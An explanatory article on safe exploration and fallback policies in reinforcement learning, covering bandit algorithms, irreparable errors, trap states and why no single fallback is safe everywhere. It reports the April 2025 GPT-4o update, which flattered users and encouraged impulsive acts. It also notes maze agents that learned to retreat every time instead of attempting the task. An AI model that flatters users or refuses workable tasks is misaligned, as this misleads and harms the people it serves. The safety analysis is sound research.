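# Safe exploration in deployed AI systems, and why no fallback policy is safe everywhere

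## What exploration and fallback mean

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learning system improve by trial while keeping the chance of serious harm acceptably low. It arises mostly in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning where a system receives a numerical score for what it does and adjusts its behaviour to raise that score. Because nobody gives the system the right answers in advance, it has to find them by acting, and some of its actions may do damage that later improvement cannot undo. Engineers therefore often provide a fallback, something for the system to do instead, such as stopping or calling a person, when it meets a situation it may handle badly. Whether the fallback is itself safe depends on the situation in which the system uses it.

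### A single decision

Suppose an electricity company runs an assistant trained to answer customers' messages about bills, meter readings and changes of address. A customer then sends a message unlike any in the training data, saying that a storm has brought a cable down across the drive and asking whether it is all right to push it aside with a broom handle.

The *state* is the situation as the assistant receives it: the conversation so far, the customer's account, perhaps the time of night. Its *actions* are what it can do, such as giving instructions, asking a question, declining to answer or transferring the customer to an engineer. The assistant receives a *reward* after each action, a number that represents how well things went. The company might base this number on the customer's rating, or on whether the problem went away without a second message. A *policy* is the rule that determines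 which action to take in each state. For a very small problem, a policy could be a table with one line per state. Here it is a neural network, which produces some reply to any message, including one about a downed cable.

### How a system explores

Suppose the company's assistant has two stock replies to customers who complain of a high bill. Reply A has settled the matter for four customers out of five. The assistant has sent reply B only once, without success. It *exploits* when it sends A, which looks best now, and *explores* when it sends B at least partly to find out how good it is. The two aims compete because, as *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains, the learner's choices determine which rewards it observes, so the assistant learns nothing about B when it sends A.

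Mathematicians study this conflict in its barest form as the multi-armed bandit, named after a slot machine with several levers, or "arms", each paying out at its own unknown rate. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, traces the subject back to 1933. The usual yardstick is *regret*, the reward lost, in total, compared with the best policy or with some other stated policy. Over T rounds it is a sum:

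Regret(T) = Σ (reward of the comparison policy in round t − reward received in round t), for t = 1 to T.

Low regret means different things depending on what the learner is compared with. In the bandit problem, the comparison is normally with the best arm. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) compares the learner with a mentor, a person or system that the learner can ask what to do, so low regret there means doing nearly as well as the mentor, however good or bad the mentor is. In both cases, the usual goal is for regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

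A system that only exploits can miss this goal badly. If B is actually the better reply and its one failure was bad luck, the assistant will keep sending A and never discover the mistake unless something makes it try B again.

The simplest method is *epsilon-greedy*. The system picks an action at random in a small share ε (epsilon) of rounds, and otherwise takes the action that looks best. Suppose A settles 80 per cent of complaints and B settles 50 per cent, and the assistant has learned that A is better but still picks at random one time in ten. Half of those random picks are B. Out of 1,000 customers, about 50 get the worse reply, and the expected regret is 50 × 0.3, or 15 unsettled complaints. Out of 10,000 customers, it is 150. Because the loss keeps growing at the same rate, *Online Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, recommends shrinking ε over time. Even with a well-chosen ε,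 the method is crude because its random picks fall on hopeless arms as often as on promising ones, and *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) gives its regret as growing in proportion to T^(2/3).

*Optimism* directs the trials better. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes the principle as collecting all the environments that are plausible given the data so far, then making the best choice for the most favourable one. One failed attempt with B is consistent with a success rate of 30 or 90 per cent, so an optimistic system treats B as very good and sends it. The system finds a better reply if the guess is right; otherwise the failures accumulate, the plausible range drops and the system returns to A. The best-known version, the upper confidence bound algorithm, adds to each arm's average reward a bonus that is large for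 arms with few trials and shrinks as the trials accumulate. Its regret grows roughly with the square root of T. Ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, that means a loss of about 1,000 over a million rounds, against about 10,000 for epsilon-greedy.

These methods work well for choosing between replies about bills, but they are alarming for the downed cable. When epsilon-greedy explores, it is as likely to choose "yes, go ahead and push it" as any other reply. Optimism is arguably worse, because its bonus is largest for whatever the system has tried least. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) notes that exploration rules of both kinds make no attempt to avoid dangerous situations. It adds that a strategy that explores coherently over a long period could do more harm than random actions, because it can pursue a bad plan consistently. The paper also suggests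 that a little prior knowledge can make exploration safer. Someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs to know very little beforehand to see that the book is safer. Standard epsilon-greedy and optimism have no way to use such knowledge.

### Learning in use, and acting in unfamiliar situations

Whatever the assistant replies about the cable, it takes an action whose result nobody has checked. Whether that action is exploration depends on whether the assistant learns from the result. If the company lets it learn in use, the outcome of this conversation alters the policy, and the next customer with a cable on the drive may get a better answer. If the policy was fixed before release, that customer gets the same answer, or another drawn from the same probabilities. The first customer runs the same risk in both cases, but nobody learns from the outcome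 when the policy is fixed.

People often confuse a system that explores in order to learn with a system that has a fixed policy and acts in a situation it does not understand. The difference matters because the usual defence of exploration is that present losses lead to later gains. A system with a fixed policy does not learn from its actions, so the expected harm of each action must be weighed against the good that action does by itself.

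Amodei and colleagues discuss exploration and unfamiliar situations in separate sections, though their abstract groups both under undesirable behaviour during learning. They illustrate both with an office-cleaning robot. In the exploration example, the robot experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet. In the other, it meets office pets for the first time and tries to wash them with soap because its policy treats soap as right for dirty things. Setting ε, the probability of a random action, to zero would prevent random trials that put the mop in the outlet, but the robot would still try to wash the pets with soap.

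The pets example shows *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in a system's training and those it meets in use. A situation unlike the training data is *out of distribution*. Training a system to generalise correctly cannot always solve this problem. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda by Plaut from the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee on a surface that is always clear, then finds a vase in the way when in use. Breaking the vase might be bad, good or unimportant, and no amount of cleverness would tell the robot which, because all three are compatible with everything in its training. More varied training could teach it about vases but would leave the same problem with the next unfamiliar object, and Plaut argues that some shift is inevitable because the world keeps changing. The system may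 also give no sign of trouble. Amodei and colleagues reported that speech recognisers trained on clean recordings make many mistakes on noisy ones, yet remain highly confident in their output.

The line between learning and fixed systems is not always clear. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a system that never changes the policy it brought from training but learns from rewards in which situations to follow it. A language model with fixed weights is also hard to classify. Earlier turns of a conversation are part of its input, so it can adapt to them, but it loses the adaptation when the conversation ends. *Can large language models explore in-context?* examines whether such models explore sensibly within a single context. A company may also collect conversations from a fixed assistant and train the next version on them, in which case the benefit of learning comes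 later and to other customers.

### Errors beyond repair, and the policies around them

An *irreparable error* is a mistake whose harm no later good conduct can make up for. Plaut prefers "irreparable" to "irreversible" because some errors cannot be reversed but can still be adequately repaired. If the assistant sends a customer's bill to the wrong address, it cannot unsend it, but the company can apologise and compensate the customer. If the customer touches a live cable on the assistant's advice and dies, good service to everyone else does not make up for the death. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use "catastrophic" in the same sense. A single action may cause the damage directly, or it may lead to a trap state, a bad situation that no later action can escape.

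The *task policy* is the policy a system learned in training. It works in familiar situations and may fail in others. For the electricity company, it is the trained assistant. A *trusted baseline* is an existing policy whose results are already known to be acceptable. In a hospital this could be standard care, and for the electricity company it is the script that its telephone staff have followed for years.

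These two are easy to confuse because researchers call both the "baseline policy". Liaw and Plaut use the phrase for the policy the system learned in training, which they expect to behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs. In their review of earlier work, they also use it for a policy that satisfies the safety requirements by a known margin. The advice "when in doubt, return to the baseline" is sensible if the baseline is a trusted policy, and a family of methods that explore within constraints depends on having one. If the baseline is the task policy, the advice is circular, because the doubt was about that policy. The assistant would answer the question about the cable with the same network whose answer nobody had reason to trust. Even a trusted baseline isn't necessarily good everywhere, because its record comes from particular situations. If the telephone script has no entry for storms,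 its record has little bearing on the cable.

A *fallback action* is a single action that replaces the task policy when the system is unsure. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) builds one into a language model by adding a special symbol to the words and word fragments the model can pick next. When the model picks that symbol, the answer stops and the surrounding software refuses or defers the request. A *fallback policy* is a rule that chooses among fallback actions according to the situation. For the cable, the rule might be to transfer the customer if an engineer is on duty, and otherwise to tell the customer to stay well away and give them the emergency line's number. To *abstain* is to decline to follow the task policy, either by doing nothing or by following a fallback.

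Exploration and fallback conflict because a system that abstains learns nothing about the reward the task policy would have received. In the maze task in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), an agent can reach the goal, which counts as success, or retreat to a designated safe square, which counts as fallback; hitting a wall or running out of time is an error. With the reward for the safe square fixed at 0.4, two standard training methods made the policy retreat every time within a few training steps, and it stopped solving mazes. The same collapse occurred at every fallback reward tested from 0.3 upwards. If success is worth 1 and an error 0, an agent that solves a quarter of its mazes receives an average of 0.25 from trying and a certain 0.4 from retreating. It therefore learns to retreat, gets no more practice, and never becomes good enough at mazes for trying to yield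 the higher reward. The paper proposes a different training method that avoids the collapse, so the result is evidence against a naive way of rewarding fallback, not against fallback itself.

In all three models, the designer decides beforehand what falling back is worth and gives it the same value in every situation. Liaw and Plaut set the reward for abstaining at zero, *Knowing When to Quit* assigns one fixed reward to every abstention, and the maze has one fixed value for its safe square. But for the customer with the cable, the value of a bare refusal plainly depends on whether the emergency line is open.

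### From robot helicopters to the public

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed safe exploration as one of five practical problems in AI safety and called it "arguably the most studied" of the five. Many of their examples were machines that engineers could watch or simulate, and the standard protection was a hand-written fallback action. For example, a robot helicopter that comes too close to the ground stops following its learned policy and spins its propellers to gain height. They thought this approach was adequate where only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but doubted that it would work for running a power grid. They also briefly noted that a system waiting for a human to approve a risky action needs something safe to do in the meantime, and they listed finding it as an open challenge.

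Since then, AI systems have come into public use. Liaw and Plaut point to autonomous driving and surgical assistance, where a bad action can harm passengers or patients. Plaut adds language models that browse the web and run code, and doubts that humans can constantly supervise every system as the numbers grow, or respond quickly enough to check each action before it happens. Systems that only output recommendations to people can also put them in danger, as the assistant in the cable example could if it gave bad advice to the customer standing in the drive with a broom. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues supposed that such systems have relatively limited potential to cause harm, a judgement that has aged less well than their others.

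## How exploration causes harm that later learning cannot undo

### Small chances over many decisions

Suppose the electricity company's assistant has 20 stock replies to messages about damaged wiring. Nineteen are harmless, though some are more useful than others, and the twentieth tells the customer to move the wire. The assistant uses epsilon-greedy with ε set at 1 per cent, so it picks one of the 20 at random in one conversation out of a hundred. Suppose also that the dangerous reply never looks best. In any one conversation, the chance of sending it is 0.01 × 1/20, or 1 in 2,000. Over 10,000 conversations the assistant will send it 5 times on average, and the chance that it never does so is

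(1 − 0.0005)^10,000 ≈ 0.0067,

or about 0.7 per cent.

The company could remove the reply from the list after the first accident, which would spare about four customers but not the first. It could also lower ε, but to bring the chance of any accident in 10,000 conversations down to 1 per cent, it would have to set ε at about 0.002 per cent. The assistant would then pick a reply at random about once in 50,000 conversations and learn almost nothing about its other replies.

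The usual advice for keeping regret low is to shrink ε over time, but this leaves much the same problem. If ε is 1/t in conversation number t, the assistant makes only about ten random picks in its first 10,000 conversations, but there is about a 39 per cent chance that at least one is the dangerous reply. That chance passes 50 per cent before the millionth conversation and keeps rising towards certainty, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit. A faster schedule can keep the sum finite, but then the assistant only ever makes a limited number of random picks and may settle permanently on a poor reply.

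Liaw and Plaut observe that standard bandit algorithms begin by pulling every arm at least once. An assistant built that way is certain to send the dangerous reply within its first 20 conversations.

Adding up rewards in the usual way makes this look harmless. If a dangerous reply earns 0 and every other reply earns 1, five dangerous replies lower the total by only 5 points out of 10,000. But if the first accident leads a regulator to shut the service down permanently, the assistant earns rewards from about 2,000 conversations on average and loses the other 8,000. It chooses each reply with the same probabilities in both cases, and the totals differ only because the shutdown prevents it from continuing after an error.

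### The Heaven or Hell problem

The regulator's order puts the assistant in a trap state, because no reply it could send would restore the service. In general, even a cleverer learner cannot find out where the traps are without falling into them, and a very small example is enough to prove this.

A learner faces two actions it has never tried. One leads to Heaven, where it receives a reward of 1 in every later round, and the other leads to Hell, where it receives 0. In either case, nothing it does afterwards changes the reward. The learner may know all of this except which action leads where. The example appears in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, a treatise on what an ideal general learner could achieve. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) uses it to explain why regret guarantees need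 extra assumptions.

Let p be the probability that the learner chooses action 1. There are two possible worlds, one where action 1 leads to Heaven and one where it leads to Hell. Up to the moment of choice, the learner has seen exactly the same things in both, so p has to be the same number in both. Over T rounds, the expected regret is:

- (1 − p) × T if action 1 leads to Heaven;
- p × T if action 1 leads to Hell.

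The two amounts add up to T for every value of p, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. If the two worlds are equally likely, the expected regret is exactly T/2 whatever the learner does. Tossing a coin gives a regret of T/2 in both worlds, while always choosing action 1 gives 0 in one and T in the other. No rule has a lower worst-case regret than tossing a coin, and even then the average regret per round stays at 1/2 however long the learner runs.

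One round later, the learner finds out which world it is in, but from then on its actions make no difference. More data, more computing power and a better algorithm would also come too late. Plaut and colleagues describe the dilemma for any unexplored action, which the learner can neither neglect nor risk because it could lead to paradise or to disaster.

Real systems are rarely so ignorant, and may suspect that using the broom handle on the cable is a bad idea without having to try it. If the learner has sound reason to be 99 per cent sure that action 1 leads to Heaven, it should take action 1, and its expected regret falls from T/2 to T/100. Expected regret still grows in proportion to T, because one learner in a hundred ends up in Hell and stays there. The improvement also comes entirely from what the learner knew before it acted, so it is only as good as that knowledge.

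*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests what happens when prior knowledge is wrong. It uses a "trap bandit", where the world may be safe or risky and an arm with a high reward is trapped in the risky world. Ordinary Bayesian learners start with a probability for each kind of world and revise it as evidence arrives. When their starting probabilities wrongly made the world look mostly safe, they pulled the trapped arm repeatedly and had high rates of catastrophe. A more cautious learner, which never commits to a single probability that the world is risky, avoided most of this. But when the world had only a 1 per cent chance of being risky, the cautious learner had substantially higher regret than the ordinary ones, meaning it lost more reward. A designer who does not know which setting applies therefore faces a milder form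 of the Heaven or Hell problem.

### What standard theory assumes

The many proofs that learning algorithms have low regret all rely on assumptions that exclude Heaven or Hell, so it does not contradict them. Liaw and Plaut identify three such assumptions: limits on the reward, periodic resets, and a world where the learner can reach every state from every other.

In a bandit problem, an action affects only the reward of its own round. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no mistake can lose more than 1, and a learner that tries every action a few times can always make up the loss. These assumptions are reasonable for replies about bills but not for the dangerous reply, because a reply that gets a customer electrocuted would score the same 0 as one that makes a customer write in a second time.

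Limits on the reward are not enough when actions also change the learner's situation. In Heaven or Hell, every reward is already 0 or 1, yet the learner can still lose all future reward. Researchers usually model such problems as a *Markov decision process*, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. Theorems about these processes therefore need a second assumption in addition to limits on the reward.

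Resets are the simplest way to make mistakes recoverable. If the learner returns to a starting state after each episode of H rounds, Heaven or Hell becomes easy. If its first guess is wrong, which happens half the time, it spends the rest of that episode in Hell, then chooses correctly in every later episode. Its total expected regret is about H/2. With 10,000 rounds split into episodes of 100, that is about 50, compared with 5,000 without resets. A chess program gets a new board after each game, and a simulated robot gets a new body, but the customer with the cable on the drive gets no reset.

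Designers sometimes impose episodes on a problem that does not have them. Osband and Van Roy suggest that a power plant's production levels might sensibly be treated as a problem with one-day episodes. That is probably fine for production levels, but if the learner wrecks a turbine one day, the turbine is still wrecked the next. They also note that discounting, the common practice of giving later rewards less weight, has a similar effect. If each round counts for 99 per cent of the one before, an eternity in Hell counts only as much as 100 rounds there at full weight.

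When there are no resets, the theory instead assumes that the learner can get back on its own. Bartlett and Tewari (2012), in *REGAL*, set out the usual versions of this assumption. In an *ergodic* process, the learner can get from any state to any other under every policy. In a *communicating* process, for every pair of states, at least one policy leads from one to the other. The broadest class they consider, the *weakly communicating* processes, also allows some states that the learner eventually leaves for good whatever it does. They say that regret guarantees are impossible for Markov decision processes in general, because the learner may end up in a state from which it cannot reach the high-reward states.

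The guarantees also weaken when a state is hard to leave, even if it is not a complete trap. Bartlett and Tewari cite an algorithm for communicating processes whose regret grows with the square root of T, the number of rounds, multiplied by the *diameter* of the process. The diameter is the average number of steps the learner needs, by the fastest route, to get from one state to another in the hardest case. Over a million rounds, the square root of T is 1,000. If the diameter is more than 1,000 steps, the guaranteed limit on regret exceeds a million, which is the most the learner could lose anyway. A mistake that takes years to fix may therefore be as bad as a permanent one for a system that runs for only a few years.

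An irreversible move can also be harmless. Bartlett and Tewari give an example with two states, where the learner can never return from the second to the first, but the second is better. The ordinary diameter is then infinite. They propose measuring only how long the learner needs to reach the best state, which is finite in their example. Safety depends on whether the learner can still reach a good state, so assuming that it can always retrace its steps is stronger than necessary.

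*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested how much practical methods rely on being able to go back. Its environments contain a region where a force pulls the machine in, and the experimenters gradually made escape harder. The methods tested included some that learn a separate policy for returning to the start, some that learn under safety constraints, and one that tries to undo its own actions. As escape became harder, machines using any of these methods were trapped more often, while learners with resets kept improving steadily. The learned return policies worked when a deviation was easy to reverse but failed where the force was stronger than the machine's motors, because no policy could have brought the machine back.

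One method, which plans with a learned model of its surroundings, had a more mixed result. The trap caught it more often during exploration as the dangerous region grew, but its final policy crossed the region at high speed without capture. A buyer who tested only the final policy would see no captures, and would not know that machines would have been lost if the exploration had happened outside a laboratory.

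### When the first action has no limit on its cost

In Heaven or Hell the loss builds up over many rounds. Liaw and Plaut prove in their Theorem 4.1 that a single round is enough if the reward has no lower limit. In each round of their model, the learner receives an input and either commits, which means following the task policy, or abstains and receives 0. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. A familiar point represents the training data, and an input's distance from that point measures how far out of distribution it is. Committing is worthwhile at the familiar point. Elsewhere its reward may fall, but by no more than a fixed number L per unit of distance, so similar inputs have similar results.

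The theorem concerns inputs whose average distance from the familiar point is infinite. For any such distribution of inputs, there is a reward function under which every algorithm that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret.

The proof takes only a few steps:

1. Let the reward for committing be 1 at the familiar point and let it fall by L with each unit of distance. An input at distance d then pays 1 − Ld.
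2. Abstaining would have paid 0. A learner that commits to this input therefore has a regret of at least Ld − 1.
3. The learner commits to its first input whatever the distance, so its average regret in that round is at least L times the average distance, minus 1.
4. The average distance is infinite, so the average regret is infinite too. Later rounds cannot reduce it, because the comparison is with the better of the two actions in each round, and no learner does better than that.

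The average distance can be infinite even though every input lies at a finite distance. Suppose that half of all inputs lie further away than 2 units, a quarter further than 4, an eighth further than 8, and so on. Then a quarter of the inputs lie between 2 and 4, which adds at least 1/4 × 2, or a half, to the average. An eighth lie between 4 and 8, which adds at least 1/8 × 4, another half. Each further doubling of the distance adds at least another half, so the average has no finite value.

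In this example, if L is 1 and the chance of an input beyond distance d is 1/d for every d above 1, half of all learners that commit to their first input lose 1 or less, but one in a thousand loses 999 or more. A company that tried ten such systems would probably see moderate losses and conclude that the risk was moderate.

No real accident does infinite harm, and the expected regret becomes finite once the distance is capped. If every distance above a million units in the example counted as a million, the expected regret in the first round would be only about 14. The theorem also proves only that a bad reward function exists, not that every reward function is bad. It is useful because it shows that the usual defence of exploration requires a limit on the harm a mistake can do, and that someone has to know roughly what that limit is.

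Liaw and Plaut add that the proof still holds if the learner commits in the first round with some fixed probability, or if it first abstains for a fixed number of rounds. Epsilon-greedy therefore fails for any fixed ε, because even a small share of an infinite amount is infinite. Waiting does not help because the learner finds out nothing about the payoff from committing while it abstains. A learner can avoid this result by checking how far away an input is before it acts, as Liaw and Plaut's proposed algorithm does.

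### Exploring until destroyed or incapacitated

Regret may be too harsh a measure. In Heaven or Hell, it grows forever because of one choice that the learner had to make without any information. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* proposes counting that choice as one wrong decision instead of T lost rewards, and calls this fairer. This idea leads to a gentler standard, *asymptotic optimality*, which a learner meets if it eventually does as well as anyone could from the position it is then in. A learner in Hell meets it at once because all its actions are equally good, so Plaut and colleagues reject the standard for high-stakes uses.

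In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) found that even this weak standard requires too much exploration. Roughly, an agent certain to become optimal in every environment will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated. How widely this result applies depends on exactly what the guarantee of optimality and the conclusion mean.

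The guarantee has to cover every *computable* environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate as accurately as one likes. Such an environment may contain traps, may change over time and need never restart. Let V* be the value of the best possible policy after a given history, and let V be the value of the agent's own policy after the same history. *Strong* asymptotic optimality requires that, in each of these environments,

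V* − V → 0 as time goes on, with probability 1.

*Weak* asymptotic optimality requires only that the average of this gap over time goes to 0.

Cohen and colleagues make one assumption, called No Heaven, about the agent's actual environment. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and No Heaven excludes any course of action whose value approaches 1, meaning nearly the highest reward forever. The highest reward can still occur infinitely often, as long as it does not fill nearly all of the future that the agent cares about.

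Under these conditions, for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, any event will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible. An event stays accessible if some recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring, and some course of action of fixed length would bring the event about from there with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, then either the agent is destroyed or it eventually stops having recurring opportunities to destroy itself, in which case Cohen and colleagues call it incapacitated. For weakly optimal agents the conclusion is slightly weaker, because opportunities may still recur, but no longer as a steady share of the time.

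The proof depends on a lemma called "Try Everything". Suppose an agent tries a course of action a hundred times, finds it poor, and stops. There is a computable environment that behaves like the real one through the hundredth attempt but rewards the hundred-and-first with the highest reward forever. Nothing the agent has seen distinguishes the two. If it never makes the extra attempt, it would fail in that other environment, so it would not have the guarantee. The same reasoning applies after any number of attempts. The agent must therefore try every computable course of action infinitely often from every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

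If the agent can still be destroyed, some of those courses of action are deadly. Suppose one of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it. After 1,000 independent attempts, the agent's chance of survival is about 37 per cent. After 10,000, it is less than 1 in 20,000, and it approaches zero as the number of attempts grows.

"Incapacitated" is a loaded word for the other outcome. Cohen and colleagues defend it on the grounds that even a pen gives a person the means of self-destruction, so a real-world agent that could not destroy itself would have lost most of its abilities. They accept that the word does not suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself. An agent in a thoroughly safe environment also meets the definition without having lost anything. The result is alarming only where the agent can still reach dangers, as a system that operates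 among people normally can.

The theorem holds for any event that can be defined by the agent's history of actions, observations and rewards. Cohen and colleagues concentrate on the agent's own destruction, but the event could also be an injury to a bystander that shows up in the agent's observations. For a company whose assistant answers questions about live cables, such an injury is more relevant than the loss of the assistant.

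However, the theorem sets no time limit on when the harm occurs, so an agent might survive for longer than anybody intends to run it. Very few systems also have the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues discuss three theoretical agents that do, and all three try everything whether or not the No Heaven assumption holds. Ordinary epsilon-greedy lacks the guarantee in such general environments because it can miss events that become visible only at ever longer intervals.

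The theorem does not apply to a learner that gives up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a Bayesian agent with two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent initially sees a 50 per cent chance that this time will never come. Each later reward counts for 90 per cent of the one before. At the start, trying action 1 once is worthwhile because it raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it again at step 100 and still receives 0, it becomes about 99 per cent sure that action 1 will never give a reward. Another try would then be worth at most about 0.455, less than the 0.5 from staying with action 0, so the agent stops exploring for good.

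It may be wrong to stop trying action 1, because it might begin to give reward at step 101. Cohen and colleagues still consider stopping reasonable. They write that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough, and worried that he might miss a great opportunity by never testing it. He decided not to try, which meant he was not asymptotically optimal. Any system that has to stay safe must likewise leave some possibilities untested, and accept that a few of them may have been good.

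### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

These results are about idealised learners. In April 2025 OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT for all its users, found within days that the change was harmful, and reversed it. The episode shows how exploration works in a widely used consumer product, and where it differs from the theory.

According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The update was to GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI had launched in ChatGPT the previous May and had already updated several times. A longer account published on 2 May, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company makes such updates. The company takes a model already trained on a large body of text, trains it on examples of good answers, and then applies reinforcement learning. In that last stage, the model writes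 answers to prompts, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter and agree with users in order to please them. Thumbs-up data can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably encouraged sycophancy while the primary signal restrained it less. This was OpenAI's early assessment, and the company does not report an experiment that separates the effect of each change.

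OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good before release. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy specifically, although people in the company had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI went with the figures over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

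OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. The new version flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI linked this with risks to mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. Late on Sunday night, to reduce the harm quickly, it changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

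The A/B test counts as exploration because OpenAI gave some users a version of the model whose effects it did not know, partly to learn those effects. The model itself was not exploring in the strict sense, because it was not flattering users to find out what flattery does.

The full release is harder to classify. OpenAI launched the update because it believed the new version was better, which makes the release look like exploitation based on a mistaken estimate. But it also watched the results and acted on them, and it writes that real-world use helps it spot problems that its evaluations miss. "A trial on a whole population" is probably the fairest description. Unlike patients in a clinical trial, users had not agreed to take part, and OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It later promised several changes, including a test phase that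 users could choose to join.

A system with an exploration rate (ε) of 1 per cent tries an untested action in one decision in a hundred, and its designers can lower that rate. A full release of a new version exposes every user at once, and no setting inside the model limits that exposure. Testing the version on a small group first gives only partial protection, even if the test measures the right thing. If a new version seriously harmed one user in 100,000, for example, a test on 10,000 people would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding no cases, while a release to 500 million would seriously harm about 5,000.

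The test also measured the wrong thing, and a larger sample would not have fixed that. Bandit algorithms recover from a bad choice because a bad arm yields low rewards, but the sycophantic version did well on users' immediate reactions. OpenAI says in its first post that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A learner relying on that feedback alone would have received no signal to return to the old version. People corrected the error by examining the model's behaviour and judging it by a different standard.

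If someone resigned from a job or broke with a relative because the updated model encouraged the impulse, restoring the old version did not undo it. Neither post reports lasting harm to anyone, so the episode is not proof that an irreparable error occurred. But an update with good test results reached a very large public in two days, and OpenAI took about two more days to withdraw it after recognising the problem.

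Exploration before release can also harm people who have never used the product. In 2026, training and test runs at AI laboratories reached real computer systems belonging to other organisations.

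## Why no single fallback is safe in every situation

A fallback is the usual protection against such harm, but the same fallback can be safe for one customer and deadly for another. If the electricity company's assistant ends the conversation about the cable, one customer will ring the emergency line and another will go back outside with the broom. If it keeps talking, it may stop the second customer from going outside, but it may also delay the first customer's call.

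### Three claims about fallbacks

People who say that there is no universal fallback may mean any of three things:

- *No action is safe everywhere.* Whatever single action a designer picks, it does serious harm in some state.
- *Nobody can write the whole rule in advance.* A designer cannot foresee every state and specify a suitable fallback for each.
- *Some states have no harmless option.* In such a state, every action open to the system does serious harm.

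The state must include facts that the system cannot see, such as whether the cable is live. Let h(s, a) be the harm from taking action a in state s, and let τ be the level above which harm is serious. "No action is safe everywhere" means that for every action a, h(s, a) > τ in some state s. "Some states have no harmless option" means that in at least one state s, h(s, a) > τ for every action a. A single state of that kind makes every action unsafe somewhere. But every action can be unsafe somewhere even if each state has a harmless action, because the harmless action can differ from state to state.

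The safest possible rule is to take the least harmful action in each state, but a system could follow it only if it knew which state it was in and how much harm each action would do there. A usable rule has to work from what the system can observe, and its author has to know the likely results. An engineer can probably write a complete rule of this kind for a vending machine. The claim that nobody can write one is plausible for public roads and open conversation, where new kinds of situation keep arising, but it is hard to prove, because past failures do not show that the task is impossible.

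People who say there is no universal fallback usually mean that no single action is safe in every situation. Some also mean that a rule for choosing among several fallback actions would not solve the problem, a stronger claim that needs further support. Neither claim requires situations in which every option is harmful, though such situations surely exist. A driverless lorry whose brakes fail above a crowded junction may be in one.

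The argument that no single fallback is safe everywhere relies on examples of realistic states where each proposed fallback does serious harm. No published theorem appears to establish the conclusion, and mathematics alone could hardly do so, because whether a fallback is dangerous depends on facts about the world, such as whether trains run on the railway line where a car stops.

It is also unclear where this argument first appeared in print. Engineers have long known that an aircraft cannot safely switch itself off in flight. In AI safety, Amodei and colleagues came close to making the argument in 2016, when they described what a system should do while it waits for a human as an open challenge. This suggests that waiting is not always safe, but they did not claim that no single answer could work everywhere.

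### Doing nothing is also an action

Much of the theory assumes that at least one safe option is always available. Liaw and Plaut explicitly assume that their learner can always safely abstain, and they cite six earlier papers that also rely on a safe fallback action. Plaut suggests that a system waiting for help could do nothing or follow some fallback policy, and he describes abstaining as following a policy "known to be safe" that may not earn much reward.

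Liaw and Plaut's fixed reward of 0 for abstaining does not by itself assume that abstaining is harmless, because it could be just a choice of scale. Suppose that in some state abstaining really earns −3 and committing to the task policy earns −2. Adding 3 to both gives 0 and 1 and leaves the regret unchanged, because regret depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The same adjustment is possible in every state.

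But the model also limits the reward for committing to at most 1. After the adjustment, abstaining can therefore be worse than committing by at most 1, while committing can be worse than abstaining by any amount. If the task policy would have given the customer with the cable a correct warning, abstaining may be far worse than committing, because the customer may die without it. Liaw and Plaut's guarantee depends on the limit, because their algorithm always abstains on very unfamiliar inputs and their proof counts the loss from each such abstention as at most 1. If abstaining could also be arbitrarily bad, the learner would again face a form of the Heaven or Hell problem.

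They defend the asymmetry by arguing that a single action can be catastrophic but rarely brings an arbitrarily large benefit. This is reasonable for a surgical robot that has not yet made a cut, but much less so for one halfway through an operation, when the patient's survival may depend on the robot continuing correctly.

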